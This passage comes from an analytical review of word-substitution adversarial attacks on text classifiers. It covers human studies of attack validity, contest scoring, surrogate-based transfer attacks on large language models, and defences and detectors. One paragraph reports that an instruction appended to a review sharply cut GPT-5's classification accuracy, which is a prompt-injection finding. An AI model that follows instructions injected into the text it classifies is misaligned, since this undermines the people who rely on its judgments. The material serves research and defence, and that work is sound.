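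Participants mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered texts and 28.1% of the altered ones. The paper emphasises the second figure, but the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of it.

The attacks differed widely. In the table, "suspected" is the share of texts that participants thought a computer had altered, and the last two columns are average ratings from 1 to 4.

| Attack | Method | Correct label | Suspected | Clarity | Meaning kept |
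|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
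| Particle swarm, sememes | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |

Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so BAE and CLARE did very badly. But participants found CLARE's texts clearer than most, which suggests that many were readable sentences that expressed a different opinion from the original. Texts from BAE and CLARE also aroused less suspicion than those from most other attacks. Words from a masked language model can make a text look human-written even when they reverse its sentiment.

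Altered text can also keep its original topic without being fully understandable. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o assigned the original topic to 76% to 82% of news stories altered by three attacks, but found only 10% to 14% of them fully understandable.

Xu and colleagues compared attacks at about the same strength to make the comparison fairer, because stronger attacks usually damage the text more. They scored six attacks with software and showed people the output of the best three, since the others often produced incoherent sentences. The target was a recurrent network that classified short business reviews. They adjusted each attack until it reduced the network's accuracy from 96.8% to about 75%, then took 50 altered reviews from each. Besides TextFooler and HotFlip, they tested TYC, which uses the gradient to find the nearest available word, much like Papernot and colleagues' attack.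 The table shows each answer's share of the workers' responses.

| Attack | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell | Reads naturally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 6% | 7% | 72% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% | 74% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% | 48% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% | 28% |

Workers also called 81% of HotFlip's texts bad paraphrases, although the texts scored 80 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals. Xu and colleagues concluded that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment.

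The ranking changed when Xu and colleagues tested the same texts on BERT, which none of the attacks had targeted. BERT misclassified TYC's texts most often and TextFooler's least often. They attribute this to TextFooler's small edits, which barely push a text across one particular classifier's decision boundary. But only a third of the judges' answers for TYC's texts matched the original sentiment, so some of BERT's "errors" on them may have been correct.

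### Does the meaning survive?

Readers can label a review correctly even if several details have changed, so Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, had crowd workers judge meaning. They tested TextFooler and a genetic attack on film and business reviews. For each combination of attack and dataset, they collected ten ratings for each of 100 random texts that had fooled the classifier. Workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning.

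Earlier studies often asked workers how "similar" the two texts were. A worker could reasonably call two sentences similar when the only change is from "superb" to "dreadful", but would be unlikely to agree that the change preserves the meaning. Morris and colleagues therefore argue that asking about similarity inflates the ratings of attacks that replace only a few words. They don't report how much the ratings differ between the two questions.

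The researchers set the pass mark at 4, which means "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. Opinions varied a lot, and for a typical text only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer. Some changes were clearly bad. TextFooler turned "always watchable yet hardly memorable" into "always watchable yet just memorable", and a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

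Morris and colleagues then looked for filter settings that people would accept, starting with TextFooler's similarity threshold for words. They showed workers pairs of words out of context and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. After comparing the answers with the words' cosine similarity, they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

Keeping that setting, they generated texts with sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts at each level. At 0.98, the average worker agreed that the meaning was the same. They also added a grammar checker to reject any swap that introduced an error. They did not change the search. The table shows the results before and after these changes, with BERT as the target.

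| Texts | Meaning rating | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | – | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | – | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word threshold had the largest effect. On film-review sentences, removing it raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

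As in the tests by Hauser and colleagues, some of the attacks that stopped working after the changes were probably good adversarial examples. Workers who saw only the words "superb" and "formidable", for instance, might not accept them as synonyms. A high threshold also favours other forms of the same word, as Chiang and Lee found. One attack that still worked turned "Skip the film" into "Skip the films".

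A better measure of meaning might exclude fewer good edits. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) concluded in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* that up to 70% of the examples from existing attacks should be discarded because they change the meaning. They also developed a new sentence encoder, and report that the rate of real successes was 1.2 to 5.1 times as high with it as with existing encoders.

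Loose filters can also make one search look better than another. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's filters, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often on film-review sentences, at 95.0% against 91.1%. With the strict filters, the rates were 12.0% for the genetic search and 10.6% for TextFooler's. TextFooler's apparent advantage in success had come from accepting worse replacements, although the genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries.

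### Can people write better attacks?

If strict filters leave so few successes, valid word swaps may be rare. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking people to find such swaps. After three practice tasks, 43 crowd workers each tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier on four long film reviews. They could only replace single words, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. The program highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's prediction and showed the new prediction after every change. Workers had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes per review.

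Crowd workers succeeded on 48.8% of 170 reviews. In a practice task where they could change the meaning, they had succeeded 86% of the time. Academics who specialised in language processing did worse than the crowd workers on the main task.

Other participants then rated the texts on five-point scales, with different people rating sentiment and naturalness. Each text received three or four ratings per question on average. The last two columns of the table cover only texts that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment.

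| Attacker | Success | Kept sentiment when successful | Loss of naturalness | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| Particle swarm, sememes | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

People often fooled the classifier by changing the review's opinion, although they were instructed not to. Their remaining texts did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any of the four programs. However, fewer than 50 of their texts qualified for this comparison, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

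People needed far fewer queries than the programs, but the figure of 10.9 excludes the queries used to produce the highlighting. Measuring each word's importance takes one query, which adds 200 queries for a 200-word review.

The sentiment of a long review can survive a few bad edits, which may explain how TextFooler scored 93% despite the poor ratings for meaning it received from Morris and colleagues' workers. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", but the participants still gave the review the most negative rating possible. Mozes and colleagues also left out 80 texts with an average sentiment rating of exactly neutral, which probably made all the attackers look better.

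### What gives an altered text away

Two studies with different designs found that people suspected altered text at similar rates. Morris and colleagues mixed unaltered film-review sentences with ones that TextFooler had altered, and asked workers which were which. The workers suspected 57% of the altered sentences and 19% of the unaltered ones. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the figures for all nine attacks together were 60% and 21%. When the first study used a stricter version of TextFooler, workers' overall accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, not far above the 50% they would get by guessing.

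Participants in the larger study also identified 45% of the changed words in texts they suspected, and 52% when they knew how many there were. They suspected 87% of the texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 26% of those they found very clear.

Dyrmishi and colleagues varied the number of changed words, up to 40% of the text. Texts with more changes seemed more suspicious, were less clear and kept less of their meaning. But the number of changes had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the right label, probably because a single word such as "dreadful" can reverse an opinion, while several odd words may leave it intact. It also didn't affect the share of changed words that participants found.

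The evidence on grammar is less clear. Morris and colleagues checked the texts with LanguageTool, which found more errors in the altered version than the original for 38% of the pairs. Many were mistakes that people rarely make, as in "a grates, lanky flick". LanguageTool found "a" before a plural 294 times in the altered texts and 20 times in the originals.

Dyrmishi and colleagues may have read the answers to a question about grammar the wrong way round. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. They report, surprisingly, that participants were more suspicious of texts without grammatical errors (73.0%) than of texts with errors (44.6%). A reversal would also explain why BERT-Attack seemed to have the fewest errors when participants saw its texts alone, but the most when they compared them with the originals. In the comparison,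 which doesn't have this problem, participants saw new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts.

More recent studies suggest that adversarial texts don't have to look unnatural. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses a language model to generate them. On a collection of business emails, its four human evaluators rated the altered texts 4.11 out of 5 for naturalness and the originals 3.93. They labelled 82% of the altered texts correctly and 84% of the originals. However, they rated how well the altered texts kept the original meaning at only 3.84. This was also a small evaluation of the paper's own method.

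*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) had 244 people rate how realistic made-up personal stories were, given a summary of the event. Altered stories did as well as unaltered ones. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a story can change in many details and still fit the summary. The true label is also easier to preserve than in a film review, since a made-up story is still made up after it is reworded.

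### Why the studies disagree

Xu and colleagues estimated that TextFooler keeps the original label 69% of the time, Dyrmishi and colleagues 86%, and Mozes and colleagues 93%. For BAE, the last two studies found 55% and 82%. The studies used different texts, classifiers and methods. Xu and colleagues counted individual answers and let workers choose "cannot tell". Dyrmishi and colleagues made participants choose "positive" or "negative", so some of the correct labels must have been lucky guesses. Mozes and colleagues averaged several ratings per text, which reduces the effect of one careless reader.

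The choice of texts also affects the results. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with many changed words. When participants read TextFooler's texts on their own, about a third of the judgements were of texts with 35% to 40% of their words changed. Jin and colleagues had reported an average of only 14% for film-review sentences, so a random sample of TextFooler's output would probably arouse less suspicion. FGA and IGA had an advantage in the comparison because they never changed more than 20% of the words. An attack's original paper is more likely to understate suspicion, since one lenient reader among only two or three judges can make a large difference.

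The instructions given to judges also affect how natural they find a text. Workers in the study by Xu and colleagues thought TextFooler's reviews read as naturally as the originals, whereas most participants in the other two studies suspected that its texts had been altered. Those participants had been told that a computer had changed some of the texts, so they were looking for faults. Someone reading reviews online gets no such warning and may overlook an odd word.

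Showing judges the original text can make an attack look better or worse, depending on what they are asked. It may have raised the 94.6% label match that Vijayaraghavan and Roy reported, but it also reveals changes that judges would otherwise miss. CLARE's texts were among the clearest when read alone, but tied for the lowest rating on meaning when participants could compare them with the originals.

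### Does an adversarial text need to look natural?

Chen, Gao and colleagues argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022) that real attackers often have no reason to hide their changes. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and still insult the reader. Splitting a swear word with a space and adding "peace peace peace" at the end may be enough, even though anyone can see the changes.

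They built an attack from such tricks. It changes characters and adds words common in harmless messages, and it needs only the target's labels. On hateful and offensive tweets, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries per text, while TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time with about 78. But on a collection of spam emails, the attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time, and none of the other attacks they tested did better than 2.2%.

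Their argument is about naturalness, not validity. Chen and colleagues give preserving the harmful meaning the same priority as fooling the classifier, but also accept that spam and fake news work better when fluent. Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasize fluency more, because a phishing email has to convince its reader after it passes the filter, and awkward wording may give it away. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) accordingly requires altered spam messages to keep their meaning and escape the reader's notice, and doesn't allow changes to web addresses or phone numbers.

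Whether naturalness matters depends on what the reader wants. In examples from Morris and colleagues, a student who submits a plagiarised paper needs correct grammar, while people who download a pirated document don't mind visible changes as long as they can read it.

A developer testing a classifier isn't trying to deceive anyone, so misspelled reviews are a fair test if users make typing errors and people still agree on the labels. But the errors should be ones that users make, and few people write "can't compares", which appears in one of the altered reviews. A test of how well a classifier understands language, like the 2017 contest, needs sentences that make sense.

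Researchers disagree about whether training data can contain obvious errors. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of the field, such errors are acceptable only when the purpose is to make a model more robust. Chen and colleagues take almost the opposite view and want small changes in training data, but not necessarily in real attacks.

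Morris and colleagues added adversarial examples from TextFooler, and separately from a stricter version of it, to BERT's training data. From 9,595 film-review sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 examples and the stricter version 825. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentences, while the stricter version's examples slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. The experiment doesn't show whether wrong labels, bad grammar or the much larger number of examples caused the small loss of accuracy.

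## Scoring the attack and reading the results

A pair breaks a system if the system gets exactly one of the two sentences right. To score a breaker team, Ettinger and colleagues multiplied each system's accuracy by the share of the team's pairs that broke it, then averaged the results over the systems:

score = (1/N) Σ accuracyᵢ × breaksᵢ / pairs

N is the number of systems, here six. Accuracyᵢ is system i's accuracy on the 500 sentences whose predictions the breakers had received, and breaksᵢ is the number of pairs that broke it. If 10 of a team's 40 pairs break a system with an accuracy of 0.8, that system's term in the average is 0.8 × 25% = 20%. A break therefore adds more to the average when the system is more accurate.

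Utrecht won with 31.17, ahead of Ohio State with 28.66, Melbourne with 19.28 and VTeX with 7.48. The table shows how often each team's pairs broke each system, in percent.

| System | Utrecht | Ohio State | Melbourne | VTeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho's baseline | 39.79 | 35.35 | 22.62 | 9.28 |
| Melbourne's phrase-trained network | 33.67 | 35.35 | 22.62 | 9.28 |
| Melbourne's sentence-trained network (the surrogate) | 39.79 | 39.39 | 39.28 | 7.21 |
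| Linear classifier using runs of up to three words | 36.73 | 38.38 | 20.23 | 6.70 |
| Oxford's convolutional network | 36.73 | 34.84 | 21.42 | 10.82 |
| Stanford's recursive network | 36.73 | 34.34 | 27.38 | 11.34 |
| Average | 37.24 | 36.28 | 25.59 | 9.11 |

Li and colleagues describe the score slightly differently. In their version, the weight is each system's F1 on the team's original sentences. (F1 is a measure between 0 and 1 that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms.) For Melbourne's originals it averaged 0.75, which gives

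25.59 × 0.75 = 19.19

The published score is 19.28. Rounding, and weighting each system separately before averaging, could easily account for the difference.

The published scores fit this version better than the organisers' formula. Dividing each team's score by its average break rate gives 0.84 for Utrecht, 0.79 for Ohio State, 0.75 for Melbourne and 0.82 for VTeX, almost exactly the average F1 on each team's originals. Under the formula, these numbers would be nearly equal, because all four teams would have the same six weights. A team therefore lost points if it chose originals that the systems classified less accurately. With Utrecht's weight of 0.84, Melbourne would have scored 21.5 and still come third.

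### How well the attack transferred

Melbourne's pairs broke the surrogate 39.28% of the time and the other five systems 22.85% of the time on average. Part of this 16-percentage-point gap comes from the surrogate being fragile. Utrecht and Ohio State didn't train against it, but their pairs also broke it 3 to 4 points more often than they broke the other systems. The remaining 13 points or so probably come from Melbourne developing its attack on a single network.

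Although the phrase-trained network has the same architecture as the surrogate, Melbourne's pairs broke it no more often than Cho's baseline. Li and colleagues think that the sentence-trained network overfits more easily, and that labels for individual phrases make training more precise. If so, the phrase-trained network may not have learned many of the accidental associations that the attack exploited.

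The two hand-written sets broke the surrogate about as often as Melbourne's did, at 39.39% for Ohio State and 39.79% for Utrecht. This result is more awkward for the method, because Melbourne queried the surrogate at nearly every step and had no advantage even there.

The definition of a break may explain some of this. A system that ignored every edit would break on every pair with a changed label, and 87 of Ohio State's 99 pairs changed the label. In one Utrecht pair, the edit changes an actor's "smoldering, humorless intensity" from "unnerving" to "hilarious", and the label changes from negative to positive. The surrogate predicted "negative" both times, so the pair counted as a break. To write such a pair, a person only has to guess that the classifier will miss the change. Melbourne's learner searched for edits that changed the prediction, which may well be harder.

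The definition also affects the builders' results, because a system that gets both sentences wrong doesn't count as broken. A low break rate can therefore reflect errors as well as robustness. Cho's deliberately simple baseline had the highest average F1 across all the breakers' sentences, at 0.528, but the phrase-trained network had the lowest overall break rate, at 24.39%. Stanford's network had the lowest F1, at 0.457, but broke less often than the surrogate (25.96% against 28.57%).

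Li and colleagues found that their networks handled an added "not" or the prefix "un-" fairly well, but tended to miss a change from "more than" to "less than". The Stanford and Oxford networks did no better on such edits, although Li and colleagues had expected them to because they are better suited to sentence structure.

### Two pairs, six systems

The organisers print the six systems' predictions for two Melbourne pairs. The first pair changes "unexpected delight" to "thrill", and both versions are labelled positive. In the second pair, the original ends "any more meaty and muscular than this" and is labelled positive. The altered version moves "this" to the front, so it begins "This doesn't get any more meaty and muscular than", and is labelled negative.

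| System | "Delight" (positive) | "Thrill" (positive) | Break? | "Meaty", original (positive) | "Meaty", reordered (negative) | Break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho's baseline | positive | negative | yes | negative | negative | yes |
| Phrase-trained | positive | positive | no | positive | positive | yes |
| Surrogate | positive | positive | no | negative | negative | yes |
| Linear | negative | negative | no | negative | positive | no |
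| Oxford | positive | positive | no | negative | negative | yes |
| Stanford | positive | neutral | yes | negative | neutral | no |

Stanford's network could answer "neutral". Ettinger and colleagues count this as an error in the second pair, so the table also counts it as an error in the first.

"Thrill" fooled Cho's baseline, which surprised the organisers because the word usually signals praise.

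The second pair broke four systems, but only the phrase-trained network got the altered sentence wrong. Cho's baseline, the surrogate and Oxford's network predicted "negative" for both sentences, so their only error was on the original, and the edit didn't cause it. The pair is still a useful test because it shows that the new word order didn't change their answer. But the organisers point out that such a diffuse change makes it hard to tell exactly why a system broke.

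The surrogate classified the altered sentence correctly in both pairs, even though its output had guided the attack. The organisers picked examples that broke some systems but not others, so these two pairs may not be typical of the 42.

### Half-counts and missing breaks

Neither the Melbourne paper nor the organisers' report discusses two oddities in these numbers. The first is that the break rates don't correspond to whole pairs. A pair either breaks a system or doesn't, but 39.28% of 42 pairs is 16.5 pairs. Four of Melbourne's other five rates also give half-counts:

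| System | Published rate | Out of 42 pairs | Out of 84 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 39.28% | 16.5 | 33 |
| Stanford | 27.38% | 11.5 | 23 |
| Cho's baseline | 22.62% | 9.5 | 19 |
| Phrase-trained | 22.62% | 9.5 | 19 |
| Oxford | 21.42% | 9 | 18 |
| Linear | 20.23% | 8.5 | 17 |

All 24 break rates correspond to whole counts if the denominator is the number of sentences instead of pairs, with 98 sentences for Utrecht, 198 for Ohio State, 84 for Melbourne and 194 for VTeX. Adding the counts also reproduces the overall rate for every system. For the surrogate, they are 39 + 78 + 33 + 14 = 164 out of 574, or 28.57%, matching the published rate.

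The simplest explanation is that someone counted the broken pairs but divided by the number of sentences, which would halve every rate. Melbourne's pairs would then have broken the surrogate 33 times out of 42, or 78.6% of the time, and the other systems 45.7% of the time on average. All four teams' scores would double, and the ranking would stay the same.

The rates could instead be the share of sentences each system got wrong, but this fits VTeX's results badly. Its average rate is 9.1%, while an F1 of 0.83 on its originals suggests that the systems got roughly 17% of those wrong. On that reading, they would have had to classify nearly all the altered sentences correctly. Half-counts could also arise if the organisers gave half credit for some pairs or averaged the results over two sets of labels, though neither paper mentions this.

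The second oddity is that the break rate was 39.28% even though a filter discarded pairs with a loss difference below 1. If the program measured the loss on a true label that the edit kept, the surrogate must have misclassified the edited text in every pair that passed, because it gave that label a probability of at most 0.37. Such a pair counts as a break if the surrogate classified the original correctly. If it did so for about three-quarters of the originals, in line with the average F1 of 0.75, the break rate should have been around 75%.

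The halved rates would explain this too, since 78.6% is close to what the filter predicts. But the puzzle has several other possible explanations:

- The program may have measured the loss on the flipped label, where a difference of 1 doesn't guarantee a wrong prediction.
- Some pairs changed the true label, so the calculation doesn't apply to them.
- The team's small grammar repairs may have undone some of the attacks.
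- The network that the team entered in the contest may have been a retrained copy of the one it attacked, with slightly different predictions.

At least one of these must be part of the answer, because the surrogate got both sentences in the "thrill" pair right and the pair still reached the contest. The predictions for all 42 pairs would be enough to answer both questions.

### How much 42 pairs can show

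With 42 pairs, each pair changes the break rate by 2.4 percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 54% for the surrogate's rate and from 13% to 37% for the phrase-trained network's 22.62%. These intervals overlap, so the published rates alone don't prove that the attack worked better on the surrogate. If the true rates are twice as high, the intervals are 64% to 88% and 31% to 60%, which don't overlap.

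A better test would compare the two networks pair by pair, since both were tested on the same 42 pairs. This requires the number of pairs that broke one network but not the other, which nobody has published. With the doubled counts of 33 and 19, the difference would be statistically significant however much the breaks overlapped (the least favourable case gives a p-value of 0.02). Whether it would be significant with the published rates depends on the overlap.

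The intervals account for chance but not for how the team chose these 42 pairs. It kept them because they seemed the most promising, so the break rate doesn't measure how often the method would succeed on an ordinary review sentence.

### From breaks to attack success rates

Most later papers report an attack success rate. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, define it as the share of correctly classified originals for which the attack finds a misclassified version. Others report the classifier's accuracy after the attack, as *RL-ATTACK* does. If the attack leaves misclassified originals alone, one figure gives the other:

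success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

In the best result from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, a genetic attack reduced accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, a success rate of 92%. Another attack, BAE, reduced it to 27.6%, a success rate of 64%. But the genetic attack changed almost twice as many words, which neither accuracy nor success rate measures. Papers therefore usually also report the share of words changed, a similarity score and the number of queries.

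Breaks and successes are counted differently. The "meaty and muscular" pair broke the surrogate, but it would be excluded from the success rate because the surrogate had misclassified the original. Edits that change the true label but not the prediction can count as breaks but never as successes. A success rate is also calculated over every correctly classified text that the program attacked, whereas Melbourne submitted only its best 42. If the surrogate classified 80% of the 521 originals correctly, even 33 breaks would give a success rate of at most 8%.

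The query limit can affect an attack's success rate more than the choice of attack does. When Liu and colleagues allowed TextFooler 100 queries per text, it fooled BERT on 7.1% of long film reviews. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025), TextFooler with its default settings reduced another BERT's accuracy on the same collection from 92.1% to 10.3%, a success rate of 89%. On a long review, TextFooler can use up 100 queries ranking the words before it replaces any.

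None of these measures requires the altered text to be valid. The next table compares two hypothetical attacks on 1,000 sentences, 900 of which the classifier labels correctly.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed | 720 (80%) | 495 (55%) |
| True label also kept | 432 (48%) | 470 (52%) |
| Grammar also acceptable | 324 (36%) | 423 (47%) |
| Queries per attacked sentence | 100 | 60 |
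| Queries per changed prediction | 125 | 109 |
| Queries per fully valid example | 278 | 128 |

Attack B is stronger than attack A once people check the labels, and the grammar check widens the gap. A scores far higher only in the first row, before either check, so a paper that reported only that row would rank the attacks in the wrong order.

The lower rows may slightly understate how well both attacks can do. Each attack stops as soon as the prediction changes. If a person rejects that result, further searching might still find a valid example for the same sentence. Finding out requires building the checks into the attack, as Morris and colleagues did with their stricter filters.

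### Word substitution against large language models

A large language model can classify a review if the prompt lists the possible labels. Attackers usually see only the label the model chooses, so recent attacks run mostly on surrogate models, as the Melbourne attack did.

Liu and colleagues attack language models using four surrogates at once: ALBERT, RoBERTa, a recurrent network and a convolutional one. Their program combines the surrogates' confidence using several sets of weights, so that the attack doesn't depend on the quirks of one network. For each set, it ranks the words by the effect of deleting them and replaces them with synonyms until the text is further from the original than permitted. It then undoes the least useful changes until the text is within the limit, and repeats the process.

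To choose which texts to send to the target, the program makes small changes to each candidate and checks whether the surrogates still misclassify it on average. A text that works only with one exact wording is less likely to transfer. The attack gets ten tries and succeeds if at least one works.

On film-review sentences, the attack fooled BERT 70.2% of the time, compared with 47.1% for TextFooler with 100 queries. The next table gives the success rates in percent against three language models, with the better of two earlier transfer attacks in brackets.

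| Target | News stories | Business reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.7 (18.8) | 65.0 (12.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6 (20.4) | 72.9 (22.3) |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3 (15.6) | 64.4 (16.3) |

Ranking the candidates seems to contribute very little. In a test on business reviews with BERT as the target, the attack scores 92.7% without ranking and 99.1% with it, but the paper's other tables give 93.0% for the full attack. The 99.1% is the figure for long film reviews, so it's probably a copying error, and the true gain is about 0.3 points. Choosing the weights for diversity instead of at random added about 3 points. Most of the advantage over earlier attacks must come from elsewhere, perhaps from revising the edits repeatedly.

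*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) tests GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its program collects the target's labels for a set of texts, groups the texts and labels into three clusters by meaning, and trains a surrogate to predict the cluster. The program then replaces words with synonyms to push each text towards the cluster furthest from its meaning. This resembles Melbourne's idea of aiming at the flipped label, but adapts it to a target with many labels.

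With one try per text, the average success rate was 45.53% on tweets sorted by emotion and 41.41% on film-review sentences. With five tries, it was 69.43% and 69.37%. The number of tries doesn't include the queries needed to label the surrogate's training texts. The film-review task had five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive". Moving a sentence from "positive" to "very positive" is much easier than reversing its sentiment, and people often disagree about such distinctions, so the film-review results can't be compared directly with results for two labels.

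Both studies count changed predictions, so the true rates for valid examples are probably lower. The language models they attacked date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

An attacker who can add text has the easier option of giving the model an instruction. In *Semantics as a Shield* (2025), adding an instruction after the review reduced GPT-5's accuracy at classifying sentiment from 93.0% to 47.5%, while the older GPT-4o's fell only from 90.5% to 85.0%. This attack exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions and reveals little about how well it understands reviews.

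### Training a classifier to react less

Bouri and Saoud try to limit how much a network's output can change when a word's embedding changes slightly. For each output i and input number j, they calculate an upper limit Mᵢⱼ on the slope, that is, on how fast the output can change with that input. If the inputs change by δ, the change in output i is then at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

Suppose a word's embedding has two numbers, with limits of 3 and 5, and a synonym's embedding differs from it by 0.1 and 0.04. The output can change by at most 3 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.5. If the score for "positive" is 1.2 higher than the score for "negative" and neither score can change by more than 0.5, the gap can shrink by at most 1, so the swap can't change the prediction.

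The training loss includes the sum of all these limits, so that the network learns to classify well while keeping its slopes small. The table shows a convolutional network's percentage accuracy on long film reviews. Interval bounds, an older method, calculate the range of outputs that the permitted substitutions could produce.

| Training | Ordinary reviews | WordNet attack | Genetic attack | Particle swarm |
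|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Adversarial training | 85.0 | 63.6 | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Interval bounds | 81.7 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| Limited slopes | 90.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 84.3 |

For BERT under attack by TextFooler, limiting the slopes raised accuracy from 10.3% to 90.6%, with no loss on ordinary reviews.

These results are impressive, but they don't guarantee that no attack will work. The paper's introduction calls 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", which would mean that no permitted substitution could fool the network on those reviews, and puts it 16.7 points ahead of interval bounds. Both numbers match the results for a recurrent network under the particle swarm attack, 84.3% against 67.6%. That attack failed to find a substitution that fooled the network on those reviews, but a better search might succeed.

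A follow-up by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also penalises curvature, which is how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their bound on the output adds a second term to the first:

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

where T limits the curvature. This can't give a stronger guarantee than the original bound for the same network. M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first term is enough, and adding a positive number only loosens the bound. Penalising curvature could still help in practice by making the network smoother.

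Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% certified robust accuracy on a Yahoo dataset, about 23.4 points more than the earlier method. If this is the Yahoo question dataset from the earlier paper, the figure is surprising, because no network in that paper got more than 74.7% of the ordinary questions right. Since an attack can't raise accuracy, either the new network must be much more accurate to begin with, or the percentage must leave out texts that it misclassified before the attack.

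A defence that works against one attack may not work against another. Liu and colleagues attacked a BERT model trained on HotFlip's adversarial examples, and another protected by a defence called SHIELD. On news stories, their success rate fell from 58.8% to 33.3% against the first and 47.1% against the second. On long film reviews, it fell less, from 99.1% to 85.4% and 97.9%. They didn't test a network with limited slopes.

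Making a classifier less sensitive to word changes could also make it miss changes that should alter its prediction. Many of the hand-written pairs in the 2017 contest required the system to change its prediction when a single phrase changed. The tests by Bouri and Saoud only reward a network for keeping its prediction, so they wouldn't detect this problem.

### Detecting altered text

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to detect altered texts. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognise which words in a text another model had replaced. ELECTRA estimates the probability that each token is a replacement. The detector masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities and runs the classifier on the text with and without the masks. If the classifier's confidence in its original answer changes by more than about 0.3,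 the detector flags the text.

In the running example, the detector would ideally mask "formidable", and the classifier's confidence in "negative" would fall sharply. Masking a few words in an ordinary text should change its confidence less, because the classifier's answer normally depends on more than the least natural words.

Zhu and colleagues tested this detector on BERT classifiers with three text datasets and four word-substitution attacks. When 10% of ordinary texts were wrongly flagged, it detected between 96.3% and 100% of the altered texts. It needs only two queries per text and no attack examples for training.

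A false-alarm rate of 10% is high if attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reviews are adversarial and the detector catches 98 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 ordinary reviews, so only 9% of the flagged texts are attacks. Someone would have to read the other 990, or the site would wrongly reject them.

The texts in these tests were also fairly long, with median lengths of 44 to 161 words. Masking five tokens removes a small part of such a text but most of "A slow film with a formidable cast", so the classifier's confidence could change a great deal whether or not anyone had altered the sentence. The detector would need to mask fewer tokens and be tested again before anyone could rely on it for single sentences like those in the contest.
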